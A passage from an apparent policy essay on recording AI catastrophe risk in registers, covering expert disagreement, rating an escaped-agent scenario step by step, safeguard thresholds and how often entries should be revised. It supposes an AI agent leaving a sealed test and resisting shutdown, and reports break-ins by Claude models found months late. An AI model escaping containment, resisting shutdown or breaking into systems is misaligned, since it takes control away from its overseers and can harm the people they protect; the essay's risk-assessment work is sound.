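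A panel can always produce a number, but the number may look more solid than the evidence behind it. If experts disagreed about a five-year risk as much as the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups did about an AI catastrophe (20% against 0.12%), their estimates would span four of the British register's five likelihood bands. If an official entered only the median in the register, the minister would not see that disagreement.

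A blank field can also mislead, because a busy reader may take it as zero or leave the risk out of any comparison. A better entry gives the range and states what kind of evidence supports it, whether counts of past events, a panel's estimates, or a guess. For a catastrophe with no precedent, the owner could also put numbers on the early steps, where tests provide some data, and mark the last step as a guess. The entry on the escaped agent could give a measured rate of attempts to leave a sealed test, an estimated chance that an attempt succeeds, and a guess, labelled as such, at the chance that the agent would then resist being shut down.

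When the last step of a scenario is a guess, it makes sense to tie safeguards to the earlier steps. A company might decide to suspend internet-connected tests if the model tries to leave the test environment in more than 1 in 10,000 sealed tests. Its staff can follow that rule without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe. The frameworks' capability thresholds have the same advantage. This is a fair defence of leaving out probabilities, provided someone can tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

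### How often to revise an entry

The length of software tasks that models could complete grew 180-fold in the 23 months to February 2026, doubling about every three months, according to the METR figures that the imaginary bank used for its capability axis. At that pace, models would handle tasks about 15 times as long by the time an owner made a yearly review of an entry. With a review every three months, the length would only double between reviews, but that may still be enough to turn a harmless agent into one that can escape.

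| Document | How often it must change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic's analysis of a riskier internal model | Within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks |
| Reports on a company's most capable models under the EU's code | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Developers' frameworks under California's law | Review at least once a year |
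| Summaries of internal risks under California's law | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |

Even with the shorter intervals, the models a company has rated could be out of date by the time outsiders have checked the ratings. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR's two reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. Reviewers with continuing access to a company could shorten the delay. METR tried a version of this in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

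The rules for filling in the register change as well. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes were improvements, but a company that changes a threshold should also rate its current models against the old one, so that readers can tell whether a risk has fallen or only its definition has changed.

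Past incidents can also be discovered late. One of the four break-ins by Claude models happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An owner who reviewed the entry in April would have seen no incidents on record, because the company had not yet looked in the right place, and might have lowered the likelihood.

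A fixed review date is therefore only a fallback. The imaginary company should review its entry every three months, and also before anyone gives a more capable model access to tools, when a new supplier builds its tests, and after a similar incident elsewhere. Most of these reviews could be short. The owner would rerun the sealed tests, update the range and check whether the reason for the last rating still holds. A new scenario workshop every three months would be too much work, so the company could hold one each year and an extra one when an incident follows a path not in the register.

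Governments can update the flood and earthquake entries in national registers less often, but an AI entry left until the next edition will often describe models that people have stopped using. The UK could keep its long list on the existing schedule and check the AI-related entries every quarter, using the same questions each time so that officials can see what has changed.
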